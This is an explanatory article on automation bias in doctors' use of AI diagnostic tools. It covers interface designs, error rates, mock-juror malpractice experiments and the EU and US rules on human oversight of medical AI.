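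Having to see the case first was supposed to change the behavior of ophthalmologists who used the colors as a shortcut. Those ophthalmologists disliked it, while the ones who ignored the colors did not mind. The concern about time among those who disliked it was reasonable, because each patient had ten images, and spending 15 seconds on each instead of 5 would add 100 seconds per patient.

Doctors' respect for the system also affected how much they relied on its advice. One ophthalmologist compared being corrected by it to "the janitor that comes in and lectures the executive," but would have accepted correction from a more capable system.

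These are opinions about a prototype, and Bach and colleagues did not measure its effect on diagnoses. The three measures would probably not all affect deference in the same way. Seeing the case first should reduce the AI's influence, and writing a justification might make doctors more attached to their initial judgment. Considering the opposite should increase deference, since it appears only when the AI has found something that the doctor has not. That could be useful in screening, where missing a disease is usually worse than having to look again.

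When neither the doctor nor the AI found anything, Bach and colleagues' prototype displayed a message saying so. They included the message because the ophthalmologists found such agreement comforting. A design meant to reduce anchoring could therefore make doctors feel more reassured when both they and the AI have missed something.

Bach and colleagues suggest turning the measures on periodically instead of for every patient. This would save time, and one ophthalmologist thought it would help them start thinking for themselves again. It would also give the hospital a regular sample of unaided judgments to compare with the AI's.

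### Error rates, training and records

Doctors cannot rely on a system sensibly if they do not know what its output means. Two of the seven ophthalmologists whom Bach and colleagues interviewed were unsure what the system's colors meant, although their hospital had used it since 2018. Telling doctors which diseases a system checks for and which it does not should reduce misplaced trust in an all-clear without making them doubt its real findings.

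Error rates are useful for the same reason, but doctors need separate rates for flags and all-clears. Suppose 50 of 1,000 brain scans show bleeding, and an AI system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It will flag 45 scans with bleeding and 95 without, so 68% of its flags will be wrong. It will clear 860 scans and miss bleeding in five of them, so only 0.6% of its all-clears will be wrong. A doctor who knows only that the system is "90% accurate" may trust its flags too much and its all-clears too little, and knowing both rates could correct these mistakes.

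Doctors may not use those rates well. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues knew how accurate the AI was but still gave its predictions far too little weight. The confidence a machine reports for a particular answer can also mislead, as when the AI in Rainey's study gave a wrong answer with 99.3% confidence. A confidence figure helps only if the machine is right more often when it reports higher confidence.

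General training about bias has a weak record. Bach and colleagues cite a controlled trial that taught medical students strategies for checking their own thinking and found no reduction in diagnostic errors. They also cite criticism that studies of such teaching cover few biases and don't closely resemble real clinical work. The Pakistani trial of physicians trained to use language models could not show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

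Practice on a system's mistakes might work better than a warning that it makes them, because doctors could learn which cases it gets wrong. But they would need to find out the right answers. Most of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed that their AI made errors, but they had no feedback and kept repeating those errors.

Keeping the machine's output in the patient's record can also influence doctors. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images, and it describes false positives as a source of stress. These records let a hospital see how often its doctors disagree with the system and who was right. But doctors also know that if they dismiss a mark that turns out to be a tumor, the patient's lawyer may later find that mark in the record.

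### What mock jurors think of disagreement

That worry has some basis. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that doctors may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagreed with an AI system. The evidence comes mainly from an experiment led by the psychologist Michael Bernstein and published in 2025. More than 1,300 ordinary people acted as jurors in invented lawsuits (*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Brown University, 2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist had missed lung cancer and the patient had died.

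The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case, but the researchers varied what the AI had found. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

Participants judged the radiologist more leniently when they were told how often the AI made mistakes. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they had learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were also less likely to side against a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

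Whether a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result matters to jurors as well. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a second experiment, in which 282 people read the brain-bleed case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist still reported no bleeding, and the patient received a drug that made the damage irreversible. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result, and the other half read that the radiologist had looked at it first without the AI's result and then again with it.

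In the single-reading version, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% in the double-reading version, a difference of 22 percentage points with a margin of error of about 11. The 52.9% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment's version without AI, so reading the scan alone first may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. The patient fared no better in the double-reading version, so participants were presumably giving the radiologist credit for taking more care.

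Double reading therefore gives doctors a legal reason to record a judgment before seeing the advice, though it may not always protect them. The experiment did not include a radiologist who found the bleed unaided and then dropped the finding because the AI did not flag it. Jurors could judge a record of that change of mind more harshly than a simple miss.

All these participants read a short summary and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, which could weaken or strengthen the effect of the AI's finding. Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents so far.

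### When the advice is about treatment

Another series of experiments distinguishes disagreeing with AI from departing from standard medical care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran the first experiment with 2,000 American adults (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated it with 1,202 American adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts to decide whether care was adequate.

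All participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy had harmed her. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her physician had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The next table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

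| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as "60.07", but its other figures show that this is a misprint.)

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice received equivalent ratings. This does not mean that participants ignored the AI in those cases, because a physician who rejects nonstandard advice also gives the standard dose. Among American adults, agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points regardless of the dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points regardless of agreement. When the AI recommends a nonstandard dose, a physician can either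 agree or give the standard dose, so the two effects nearly cancel.

German physicians also gave higher ratings to decisions that agreed with the AI, by 0.24 points for the standard dose and 0.76 for the nonstandard one. Among German adults, the differences were 0.30 and 0.07. A system that relies on medical experts may therefore not remove the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

Average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale in every version, so participants generally found even the least popular decision fairly reasonable. The penalty looks milder here than in the radiology cases, perhaps partly because a doctor can defend an unusual dose as a matter of judgment, whereas a missed bleed looks like a clear error once everyone knows it was there.

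### Why deference can be safer for the doctor than for the patient

Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans that a radiologist has good reason to think are normal, and only two of those patients have the disease. If a missed disease is ten times as bad as a needless follow-up test, dismissing all the flags misses two cases and does as much harm as 20 needless tests. Acting on all of them leads to 98 needless tests, so dismissing them is better for the patients as a group.

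For the radiologist, though, the legally safest choice is to order all 100 tests, because few people sue over an extra test. Dismissing every flag would leave two patients with a missed disease and a record showing that the AI had found it. If both sued and juries decided as they did in the brain-bleed experiment, the radiologist would lose about 1.5 of the two cases on average, compared with 1.1 if there had been no AI.

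Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. The legal pressure to follow the AI is probably strongest when it flags a disease. If the AI finds nothing but the radiologist suspects a disease, reporting the suspicion is also legally safer. Fear of a lawsuit should therefore encourage doctors to act on any suspicion, their own or the AI's, but should not by itself make them defer to the AI when it finds nothing.

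These experiments measured how people judge doctors, not how doctors behave. Still, many doctors do think about lawsuits. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Disclosing error rates in court and having doctors read scans before seeing the machine's opinion could both make it less risky to disagree with the machine when disagreement is justified, though reading scans first takes time that radiologists may not have.

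In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws that would protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and publish data on their products' performance. Research that Bettelheim cites found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than regulators, the companies that sell AI or the health systems that adopt it. Liability protection could make it safer for doctors to disagree with a machine if it also covered those who override its advice. Protecting only doctors who follow the advice would give them another reason to defer.

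### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Providers of high-risk AI systems must enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of this tendency, to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard or override the output. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements would apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year.

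Awareness is a modest goal, since Skitka's students knew that their automated aid could fail and still followed its wrong instructions. The article also does not mention the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, so a provider could comply by issuing warnings that make doctors more skeptical of everything the system reports. The right to override a system is also less useful if doctors who exercise that right are more likely to lose in court.

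Under US law, decision-support software for health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets certain conditions. According to Food and Drug Administration guidance, one condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify for the exemption, even if it explains its recommendations.

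The condition is based on the assumption that professionals who can review the reasons for advice will notice when the advice is wrong. Experiments by Jabbour's and Cabitza's groups give little support for this.
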